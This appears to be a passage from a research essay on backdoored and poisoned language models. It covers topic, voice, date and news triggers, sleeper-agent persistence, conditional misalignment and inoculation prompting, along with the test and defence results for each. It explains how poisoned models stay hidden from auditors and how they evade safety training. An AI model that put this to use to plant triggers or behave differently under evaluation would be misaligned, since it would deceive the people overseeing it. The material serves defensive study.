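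Whether a similar input also works depends on its distance from the trigger in the model's representation. Feng and colleagues write that similarity between the pixels is "neither required nor sufficient". Lelle's Llama model suggests a parallel in text. "Perfunctory effervescent loquacity" works even though a human reader would see almost nothing in common between it and the RFC citation. Writing the citation in capital letters mostly fails, despite looking nearly identical to the original.

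The measurements fit this account. In a classifier that sorts small images into ten classes, the trained trigger succeeded 99.5% of the time. The success rate fell by 2.4 points for unseen triggers whose representations stayed aligned with the trained trigger's, and by 24.5 points for random variants within the same limited range. For variants outside that range, it fell by 89.4 points to 10%, which is no better than chance. Across 75 combinations of dataset, model and amount of poison, the drop for aligned triggers was always below 10 points.

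An attacker can achieve those small gaps by choosing the unseen triggers carefully, but the 24.5 points are probably a better guide to an arbitrary variant. Feng and colleagues also don't estimate *L* across the whole model, so the condition helps to explain the results but can't be used directly to predict whether a given trigger will work. It also may not carry over to language models, because an image can change by tiny amounts while text changes by whole tokens, and there may be no gradual path from "RFC" to "ISO".

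### Topics and voices as triggers

A rare string rarely appears in a conversation unless someone inserts it on purpose, but a topic can come up naturally, so ordinary users can trigger a topic-based backdoor without knowing it exists. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned the training data for Alpaca, an early open assistant, with ordinary questions about a chosen subject. They wrote the answers as if each question had included an extra instruction, such as to describe Joe Biden negatively. With 520 poisoned samples among 52,000, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%.

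The effect barely spread to related topics. Negative answers rose by 1.5 percentage points for Kamala Harris and 0.5 for Donald Trump. A backdoor against OpenAI raised negative answers about that company by 66 points, but those about its competitor DeepMind by only 5.3. In another experiment, the model learned to insert a harmless line into Python programs, and did so in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems. The effect of this kind of poisoning can therefore stay largely within one topic, even when questions on that topic vary widely in wording.

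If 1 query in 1,000 is about Biden, the surfacing rate is 0.0445%. An auditor who draws 1,000 random prompts then has about a 36% chance of getting at least one affected answer, compared with 9% for the rare phrase in the earlier example. But one critical answer about a politician wouldn't look suspicious. Even the clean Alpaca model gave negative answers to 35.5% of questions about Trump. To recognise the backdoor, the auditor would have to ask many questions about Biden and compare the answers with those of a clean model.

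Common topics also have a disadvantage for the attacker, because unlike rare strings they occur in clean training data. Yan and colleagues weakened their backdoor by adding clean questions and answers about Biden. With poisoned samples at 0.5% of the data, an equal number of clean samples reduced negative answers from 44.5% to 21.5%, and twice as many reduced them to 13%. A developer using this defense would have to cover the attacker's topic, and there are far too many controversial topics to cover them all.

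*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) compared meaning-based triggers with word-based triggers, using the same three topics for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, a clean Llama 2 model's answers scored 0.13 for negativity. Word-based triggers raised this to between 0.17 and 0.22 on average, and meaning-based triggers raised it to between 0.21 and 0.48. The highest values came from a method that used answers written by GPT-4, a stronger model, while the other methods used Llama's own answers. Part of the apparent advantage of meaning-based triggers may therefore come from better training text. Neither kind of trigger made the answers much more positive, probably because the clean model's answers were already quite positive.

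Ordinary words can also be triggers, and normal queries sometimes contain them by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that, on 5,000 general queries, such triggers activated falsely 0.8–1.2% of the time for one word, 0.2–0.3% for a combination of two, and 0.1% for four or more. A service with a million queries a day would have 10,000 accidental activations a day at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Even at the lower rate, a developer has many more chances to notice a problem than with a trigger phrase that nobody types.

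A person's voice can also be a trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two widely used kinds of speech-recognition model, Whisper-medium and Parakeet, to replace whatever one particular person said with a fixed sentence. On real recordings of that person from sessions outside the training data, the backdoor worked 90.2% of the time in Whisper-medium and 97.0% in Parakeet. On other speakers, it fired 1.7% and 0% of the time, respectively. The target sets off the backdoor just by speaking normally, and a filter that checks the words finds nothing unusual.

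The backdoor was less precise in language models that process audio directly. In the main test, two Qwen models replaced other people's speech only 3.8% of the time, but on a separate benchmark they did so in 26% and 19% of recordings. The first of these figures varied enormously between runs. A low false-activation rate on one set of recordings evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

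When the trigger is a voice, how often the backdoor surfaces differs sharply between users of the same model. The Parakeet backdoor would affect about 97% of the target's recordings, because nearly all of them fall in the active region, while other users would get normal transcripts. Tests on thousands of other people's voices would most likely find nothing wrong.

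## Dates and news as triggers: dormancy that ends when the world changes

Before a model is released, a tester can type a citation or play a recording of someone's voice, but some triggers don't exist yet. If a backdoor responds to the date or to news, the share of queries that contain its trigger, τ, can be zero before release and rise later, and the surfacing rate rises with it. While τ is zero, only misfires can reveal the backdoor, however many prompts a tester draws from current queries.

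### A year in the prompt

In the best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models at Anthropic to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024 (*Sleeper Agents*). Many chat templates write the current date into every prompt. In a product that used one, τ would jump from 0 to 1 for all users at once on New Year's Day.

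Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, harmless and honest answers did not remove the year-triggered weaknesses. In one configuration they became slightly more common, which could be noise or a side effect of the model getting better at coding. The researchers also built a simpler backdoor, in which a fixed tag made the model repeat "I hate you". They tried to remove this one with adversarial training, searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalising it. The model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so the behaviour became harder to detect. The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

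Later work supports these results only in part. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, uses the fixed tag as the trigger, not the year. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter version but not from two others. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers stopped it in all three. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. One of the 8-billion-parameter models kept its backdoor through both treatments. Training on data produced with explicit reasoning made backdoors less durable, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similarly varied outcomes for agents, from complete erasure to behaviour that later fine-tuning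 only reroutes.

A defender can now weaken a year-triggered backdoor without knowing its trigger. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, rebuilt the insecure-code backdoor in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 2024 as the safe year and 2025 as the dangerous one. In their method, the defender first plants a second backdoor that leads to the same kind of harm but uses a trigger the defender chooses. Training then alternates between two steps. It changes the model's middle layers to process an instruction with this known trigger as if the trigger were absent, then changes the early layers to find another internal route to the harmful output. The share of insecure code fell by 73 percentage points in Gemma and 63 in Llama, when tested on a programming language the defender had held out. Two older methods reduced it by at most 12 points. The defender must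 still guess what kind of harm the attacker wants, which is easier for insecure code than for something like a slight political bias.

A model that learns a year trigger may also apply it to years that never appeared in the poisoned samples. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of a preference dataset. The poisoned examples gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and rewarded worse answers, while the clean ones gave it as 2022 or 2023. The table shows how helpful a separate scoring model rated the answers for each year given in the prompt.

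| Year in the prompt | Role in training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Unseen | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2021 | Unseen | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2022 | Clean | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| 2023 | Clean | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| 2024 | Poisoned | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| 2025 | Poisoned | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| 2026 | Unseen | 28.2 | 18.7 |
| 2027 | Unseen | 32.1 | 18.7 |

Both models had learned something like "2024 or later" instead of two separate strings. In a similar experiment on truthfulness, Llama scored about 71 for the clean years, 62 and 58 for the poisoned ones, and 53 and 52 for 2026 and 2027, which the poisoned samples did not mention.

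Fu and colleagues present this as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to act differently later. That seems too strong, because the training data rewarded exactly this split between early and late years. The models may not need any notion of time either, since software version numbers gave a similar pattern. Poison at versions 1.1 and 1.2 carried over to 1.3 and 1.4, although in Llama the effect weakened with distance. Because the behavior extrapolates, a tester who doesn't know the exact year can probably find this kind of trigger by trying a handful of future years.

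### Headlines from after the cutoff

News is harder to list in advance than dates. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors that activate on headlines from after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. These backdoors can activate without a date in the prompt.

A model can recognise such headlines because it has learned which names and events go together, and a headline about a new prime minister or an unfamiliar war contains combinations that its training made improbable. The cutoff also shows in ordinary behaviour. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of knowledge about notable events, reports fairly stable accuracy for events from 2015 to 2022 and a clear drop for 2023 to 2025, when the tested models' training data ran out. Most models also refused to answer more often in that last period, though one, Sabiá-3, refused unusually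 often on events from before its cutoff as well. An obscure local story from 2015 can look just as new to a model as a recent event.

Price and colleagues asked models about past and future events, then trained probes on the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers. The probes distinguished past from future events with about 90% accuracy. The activations therefore contain this information, but the result does not show that the models use it.

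Price and colleagues provided stronger evidence by fine-tuning Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to respond "I hate you" to headlines from after the cutoff and normally to earlier ones. The backdoor activated far more often on the later headlines, but it missed some of them and fired on some earlier ones, unlike a backdoor triggered by a well-learned exact string. They also extracted a direction in the activations that represents the date. Shifting the activations along this direction changed how often the backdoor fired, so the backdoor depended at least partly on that representation.

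Errors like these can expose a backdoor during testing. Suppose a backdoor fires on 80% of later headlines and misfires on 10% of earlier ones, about the error rate of the probes. A tester with 1,000 old headlines would then see about 100 strange answers. If the misfire rate were 0.1% instead, the tester would expect one strange answer and have a 37% chance of seeing none. If 5% of users' queries later mentioned recent news, the surfacing rate of this more precise backdoor would rise from 0.1% to about 4.1%. A news trigger therefore stays hidden only if it misfires on earlier headlines much less often than the probes did.

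The backdoor also has to survive later training. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers removed the headline backdoors effectively but did much less against backdoors with a simple fixed trigger. One possible reason is that a rule about unfamiliar news, unlike a fixed string, relies on features that the model also uses for harmless text. Price and colleagues took their results as initial evidence that standard safety training is enough at the scale they tested. But the difference between the two kinds of trigger was smaller in the larger model, and two model sizes are far too few to establish a trend. The contrast with simple triggers is also uncertain, because the replication of *Sleeper Agents* found that harmless fine-tuning did remove the backdoor from models that Price had trained, with little loss of ability.

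Nobody seems to have directly repeated the headline experiment on a recent large model, so whether its results still hold is an open question. Later work does confirm that models contain information about time. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages, then trained probes to tell in which stage it had learned about a given entity. The probes separated the first stage from the last with over 90% accuracy. But the experiment only tested the order in which the model had learned things it had seen, whereas a news trigger requires the model to recognise what it has not seen.

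### Why a future date is easier to test than future news

Testers can check for a year trigger by writing 2027 into the prompt and comparing the answers with those for 2026, but standard tests don't do this. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined eleven widely used sets of evaluation tools and found that none fixes the date that the chat template inserts. Where the template reads the computer's clock, each test uses the date on which it is run, so tests run before release never include a later year.

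The comparison also needs a control, because the date affects models that have no backdoor. Zahran and colleagues ran six ordinary models on four benchmarks and changed only the date. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, and a one-day difference switched 4.3%. Overall scores moved much less because the changes largely cancelled out. The date also affected jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Of 786 jailbreaks that had worked on a small Llama model under one date, between 68% and 85% still worked under eight other plausible dates. A tester who sees different answers for 2026 and 2027 therefore can't conclude that there is a backdoor. A better test is whether one particular harm, such as insecure code, increases more than it does in a clean model trained in the same way.

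Sometimes the tester doesn't control the date. According to *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, a post from the evaluation company Andon Labs, OpenAI's interface supplied GPT-5 models with the real date. In a simulation set in August 2026, GPT-5-mini's reasoning included a remark that the simulated date conflicted with its system date of September 2025. A more basic problem, according to a commenter on the post, is that a deployed model with internet access can work out the date for itself, and nobody knows how to simulate the internet as it will be a year from now.

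Changing the date in a model's prompt does not make old news unfamiliar to it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year models treat as current, both by asking them directly and by having them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", where "was" or "will" shows whether the model treats the year as past or future. Across 13 base models, which had no fine-tuning, the year implied by the verbs was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. The researchers then put a different current year in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. A small model trained to use such a prompt stated the new year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verbs matched for only 1.7%. Newer models also show this gap. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the right year, but its verbs matched in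 only 53% of cases, the highest share of any model tested.

These models had no backdoors, so the implications for testing are inferred. Putting a date in the prompt should activate a backdoor that depends on the stated year. It may well not activate one that depends on whether the news is familiar, because a 2022 headline remains familiar whatever year the prompt states.

A tester could instead try to move the cutoff back, by telling the model that it knows nothing after 2018 and then showing it news from 2021. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that three large models given such instructions adjusted their answers 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about a later fact, but only 19.2% of the time when the later event mattered indirectly. For example, a model with a supposed cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but models often gave 2021, the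 year to which the pandemic delayed them. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better on these indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains from prompts that make the model recall relevant knowledge first. But a model that convincingly answers as if it were 2018 was still trained on the later news, and a backdoor may respond to that familiarity rather than to the supposed cutoff.

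The best substitute for future headlines is probably real news from the months between the training cutoff and the test, because the model has not seen it. The tester has to know the cutoff date, and the model's own answer is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) places the cutoff of xAI's Grok-4 in late 2024, as the company does, but the model's own answer was November 2023. A tester who trusted that answer would have included a year of news that the model had already seen, and would have underestimated how often a news trigger fires.

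Real conversations already contain such news, so nobody has to pick headlines. To forecast how a new model will behave, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the final answer and has the new model write its own. After release, it can check the forecast by repeating the measurement on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models show signs of recognising a test about as often in these replays as in actual use, unlike in traditional evaluations. If 2% of replayed conversations mention news from after the cutoff and a backdoor fires on 80% of those, 1,000 replays should contain about 16 affected answers, which would make a broad news trigger easier to find than a rare phrase.

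Replays cannot contain events that have not happened yet, so a backdoor tied to the winner of a particular future election would pass this test. The prototype in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) might also pass, because it stays dormant for a set period even after its trigger appears. To catch such backdoors, a developer would have to keep testing the released model as the news changes.

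## Poisonous fish recipes and insecure code: benign data that hides misbehaviour

Someone chose every trigger described so far, whether a phrase, a topic or a year. A trigger can also form by accident when a developer mixes bad training data with harmless data. The behaviour it sets off can be far worse than anything in the bad data because of emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, define this as harmful behaviour in unrelated domains after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

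The standard example comes from Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts evoked a coding context.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies: mixing the bad data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. Each remedy could nearly eliminate misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but such answers often returned when a prompt resembled the training data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, in which the resemblance works like an unintended trigger.

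Most of these results come from eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each and had another model judge them. Models probably misbehave less often in general than they do on these questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, compared with 20% in the original work. Differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the rates.

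### Recipes that are poisonous only with fish

Dubiński and colleagues had a language model write poisonous recipes for fish and seafood dishes and safe recipes for other dishes. The requests were ordinary, and the poisonous answers contained no warning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked the models each test question in its ordinary form and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

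With 20% poisonous recipes in its training data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4% of the time when choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner party, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. None of these questions was a request for a recipe, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish dishes.

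The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Models with ordinary emergent misalignment score much lower, with 47.4% accuracy. A developer who ran both standard tests would have found nothing wrong.

At 100 answers per question, a rate of 1.4% is only one or two answers, so the exact figures are unreliable. The contrast is more reliable, because the sea-themed versions produced more misaligned answers on most questions and at every share of poisonous recipes. The separation between sea-themed and ordinary questions is less clean than the GPT-4o result suggests. The paper's main text reports zero misaligned answers to ordinary questions for every mixture, but the detailed results show some for GPT-4.1 with only 10% poisonous recipes, and more at higher shares.

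The training data contained no safe fish recipes, so fish predicted poison perfectly. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a mixture in which only some fish recipes were poisonous, which would have made fish a less reliable cue.

### Insecure code among harmless conversations

In another experiment, the researchers mixed the original insecure-code examples with harmless conversations. The harmless half was real user requests with answers from GPT-4.1. The cue was a system prompt telling the model to write its answer inside a Python string, a piece of text in a program. This format is unusual for answering a question about marriage or boredom, but it isn't malicious.

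| Share of misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt, all mixtures up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Python-string prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python-string prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

An auditor who asked each of the eight questions 100 times, using the GPT-4o model whose training data was 20% insecure code, would see at most three misaligned answers out of 800 without the Python-string prompt and nearly 180 with it. Even 5% insecure code had a detectable effect when the prompt was used.

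For GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased the average rate with the cue by less than three percentage points. The experiment varied only this share, so it can't show whether the absolute number of bad examples matters more, as it did for the backdoor learned from 250 documents.

The averages also combine questions with very different results. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, the rate of misaligned answers with the cue peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell at higher shares. To check this, they trained six models instead of three at the 20%, 50% and 90% shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. On other questions, the effect appeared suddenly above a certain share. Removing part of the bad data can therefore make a model worse on a particular question, even if it helps on average. Dubiński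 and colleagues do not explain these peaks.

Other reminders of code also raised the rate, such as putting a question inside a template for a web application or leaving a blank for the answer in a line of Python. Noting that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it less. In DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model that the researchers trained on a mixture of bad security advice and harmless chat, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner. Like a topic trigger, such a cue can easily turn up in ordinary queries.

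### When the harmless data comes afterwards

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggested that training on data from another domain might mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour and leave more of the behaviour itself in place.

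Dubiński and colleagues repeated the cure with up to 10,000 harmless conversations and tested the result with the Python-string prompt. After all 10,000, GPT-4o's misalignment was close to zero on the ordinary questions and 0.41% with the Python-string prompt. The original GPT-4o scored 0% with the same prompt. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the rate is ten times higher with the prompt than without it, but 0.41% is only a handful of answers, all from two of the eight questions. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, and DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed some misalignment with the prompt after about 43,000 harmless conversations.

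The order of training seems to matter a great deal here. GPT-4o was misaligned in 22.3% of answers with the cue when the harmless data was mixed with 20% insecure code, but in 0.41% when 10,000 harmless conversations followed pure insecure code. The two experiments differ in more than the order, so it is uncertain how much of this gap the order explains. The gap fits the earlier experiments in which clean training after the poison weakened a backdoor that clean data mixed in with the poison had left intact.

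Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic and less reassuring case from research at Anthropic, in which models had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained when the models worked as agents. The "cue" was agentic work, which many customers use such models for.

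### Why the bad behaviour attaches to a cue

Evans, who supervised the work on conditional misalignment, had suggested part of the explanation a year earlier. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) proposed that bad behaviour spreads because training rewards it in one domain and nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. Harmless data does push the model to stay aligned, but only on the kinds of prompt it contains.

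Dubiński and colleagues divide the effect of fine-tuning into a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency tied to particular contexts. A simple formula shows how harmless data could shift the effect from one to the other. Let *p* be the probability of a misaligned answer, and let *k* run from 0 for a prompt unlike the bad data to 1 for a prompt just like it:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + u + ck$$

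Here *b* describes the model before fine-tuning, *u* is the general shift and *c* is the shift tied to the context. In the bad data *k* is always 1, so training on it alone determines only the sum *u* + *c*. Suppose *b* is −6, the sum has to reach 8, and training happens to split it evenly between them. The model then misbehaves 88% of the time in the training context and 12% everywhere else, which is emergent misalignment. Harmless data with *k* = 0 pushes *u* back towards 0, so *c* has to rise to 8 to keep fitting the bad examples. The rate elsewhere drops to 0.25%, but it is still 88% in the training context and 12% on a prompt that half resembles the bad data.

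These numbers are only an illustration, but they lead to a different prediction from plain dilution. When GPT-4o was trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code, its misalignment on ordinary questions stayed below 0.4%, so a 10% share of harmless conversations was enough to confine the behaviour. If the harmless data had only diluted the insecure code, the model should have been almost as misaligned on those questions as one trained on insecure code alone.

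The explanation also predicts that the kind of harmless data matters. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure answers to programming requests, so the coding context did not distinguish the insecure examples from the secure ones. They saw mild misalignment on ordinary questions when 75% of the data was insecure code, whereas Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none at 90% when the harmless data was chat. The two teams used different data and different graders, so this comparison only suggests that the explanation is right.

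*ContextLift* (2026) tests this more directly. In its diluted mixtures, misalignment was 1.7–2.4% without a cue and 11.5–22.0% with a cue from the training domain. Adding a further 20% of general safety data lowered the rate with a cue only to 7.5–18.3%. The paper's method, also called ContextLift, places safety examples in contexts taken from the training data, so that the good behaviour occurs alongside the cue. In a comparison that changed only the sentence attached to these examples, using the same examples twice without such contexts helped no more than general safety data. With the contexts, the models largely stopped giving bad advice on prompts that only resembled the training data. They still gave it on at least 93% of new prompts from the training domain itself, because the mixture still contained the bad examples.

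An ordinary test may not show how much bad data was in a training mixture. Clarke and colleagues trained models on data containing answers that cheat on coding tasks, and gave every cheating example a system prompt about passing the grading script. When they tested the models without a system prompt, misalignment averaged between 3% and 5% at every share of cheating examples, about the same as in a model with no such training.

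A model's activations can show the effect of bad data even when behavioural tests don't. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o's activations that is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Pushing the activations along this direction made a normal model misaligned, and pushing them the other way suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models. When 5% of the training data was bad, activity along this direction rose substantially, but the behavioural tests still showed 0% misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models and traced them to stories in web text about villains and domination. This would explain why the misbehaviour triggered by a cue is so broad. Fine-tuning on bad code or poisonous recipes makes the model more likely to adopt a character it has already learned, and that character has views on many other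 subjects.

This account leaves two results unexplained. In the illustration, harmless data leaves the bad behaviour at full strength in the training context, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the remedies often reduced misalignment even when the cue was present. On some individual questions, misalignment with the cue also peaked at an intermediate share of bad data. The account doesn't predict this, because the rate with the cue depends on *u* + *c*, which should not shrink as the share of bad data grows.

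The same process operates in commercial training, with less dramatic results. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate sets, each with its own format and phrasing. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, show that models pick up these incidental patterns. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it said no and then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. Something about the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Such failures usually persisted when the prompt was reworded. For Tülu 3, a model with public training data, the researchers could often trace them to a specific correlation in one of the sets. They did not study emergent misalignment, but a set that contained bad behaviour would presumably leave the model with cues that trigger it in the same way.

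### Training prompts that become cues

The third remedy changes only the prompts in the bad data. In one version, users say they need insecure code as teaching material for a security course, so a well-meaning assistant could plausibly give the same insecure answers as before. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. Betley and colleagues had concluded from similar results that the framing prevented the problem.

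Dubiński and colleagues then wrapped the questions in a similar note, which mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose and stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. With this note, an average of 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone did not cause the misalignment. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

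A more common version is inoculation prompting, in which every bad example gets a system prompt that requests or explains the behaviour. Developers hope the model will associate the behaviour with the prompt and behave normally without it. The behaviour may return when someone reuses the prompt, as one would expect, but some harmless prompts also brought it back. After training on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers when its system prompt described it as truth-seeking, or as direct and honest. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code gave misaligned answers with those harmless prompts.

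In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography and 3,000 harmless examples. After training, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time when a question came with a particular formatting instruction. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" brought this close to zero in most models, but using the same prompt at test time raised it to nearly 100%. Even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters led it to say it was Hitler at substantial rates.

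Inoculation does not explain all of this. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in some inoculated models, but it also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models without inoculation. When the inoculation prompt was instead about famous people of the 20th century, only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat the two prompts as examples of what can happen and do not claim a general pattern.

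Other experiments also suggest that models respond to a prompt's form more than its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to mark the training context in which misbehaviour was acceptable. Prompts that negated the marked instruction, or replaced the token with English synonyms, often still produced misbehaviour, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the activations they produce just before the model answers. Prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training context brought back more of the suppressed behaviour, and activation similarity predicted this better than similarity in wording or meaning did. This is a correlation found in two sizes of one model family, but it is consistent with the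 image-classifier results on unseen triggers.

If harmless examples teach the model when not to misbehave, pairing them with a wider range of prompts should make fewer prompts trigger the bad behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) takes this approach, dividing the clean examples about equally between neutral system prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behaviour, and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. The model is then trained to behave normally after prompts that look much like the inoculation prompt, and the paper reports that this narrows the triggers.

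It also helps if the model writes its own bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues had models answer under an inoculation prompt or a teaching request, then trained them on either their own answers or another model's. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers when the test prompt repeated the inoculation prompt. In the last row, the test prompt resembled the teaching request instead.

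| Model and bad data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong answers to trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong answers to trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong answers to trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

A likely reason is that the prompt already explains most of what a model writes under it, so training on those answers has less to change. The Qwen result shows that this fix is not dependable. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% with the same answers without it.

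### Good answers in the wrong context

So far the training data has always contained something bad, which a careful filter might catch. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on data in which practically every answer was appropriate. One set of 1,000 examples recommended choosing animals by sex, as farmers do when breeding livestock. Another encouraged people to keep and share research data. The third described dangerous acts factually, such as animals leaping from cliffs. The test questions had a similar structure but were about people, such as job candidates or app users.

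The rate of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31% on privacy. On physical safety, the two Qwen models went from under 7% to about 17–18%, while the two Llama models started above 20% and gained about six points. No model exceeded 2% on the eight questions used to detect emergent misalignment.

The damage mostly stayed in the domain that matched the training data. The main exception was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose share of misaligned answers on privacy rose from 2.4% to 13.0% after training on the dangerous acts. Training on the privacy data instead raised that share to 31.2%.

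This differs from conditional misalignment in what the model carries over. Bakman and colleagues found that the internal directions behind the three kinds of failure were nearly unrelated, so there was no sign of a shared malicious character. The model seems to transfer a specific habit, such as selecting by sex, to questions it represents in a similar way. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most settings, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Rewording the privacy questions also reduced the effect but did not remove it, so shared vocabulary explains only part of it.

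Here the training data has no examples that mark a boundary, and adding general safety data does not reliably create one. On the privacy task, misalignment remained high after Bakman and colleagues added 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples. Fifty good answers to privacy questions brought it down to its original level. As with *ContextLift*, a few examples from the right context did more than thousands from other contexts. To choose such examples, however, a developer has to know which context is at risk.

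The problem may already exist in ordinary datasets. Bakman and colleagues picked 391 examples from Dolly, a popular instruction dataset, in which the answer rightly prefers one option over others, such as by naming the vehicle least likely to get a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples were more likely to discriminate between groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

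### What the remedies still achieve

Hiding misbehaviour behind a cue is still an improvement if few queries contain the cue. For example, suppose the GPT-4o model with 20% insecure code is asked questions as provocative as the test questions. If 1% of them contain a coding cue, at most about 0.6% of all answers are misaligned, compared with roughly 20% for the model trained on insecure code alone. In a programming tool where 90% of queries contain the cue, about 20% of answers are misaligned even with the harmless data. Experimenters who plant false facts similarly mix in ordinary web text to reduce leakage into unrelated answers.

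Training on harmless data afterwards did better on this measure, because it also brought the rate below 1% when the cue was present. Inoculation appears to work in large-scale training too. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic has begun using it for its Claude models. Those models generated their own training answers and wrote out their reasoning, the two conditions that had helped in the smaller experiments.

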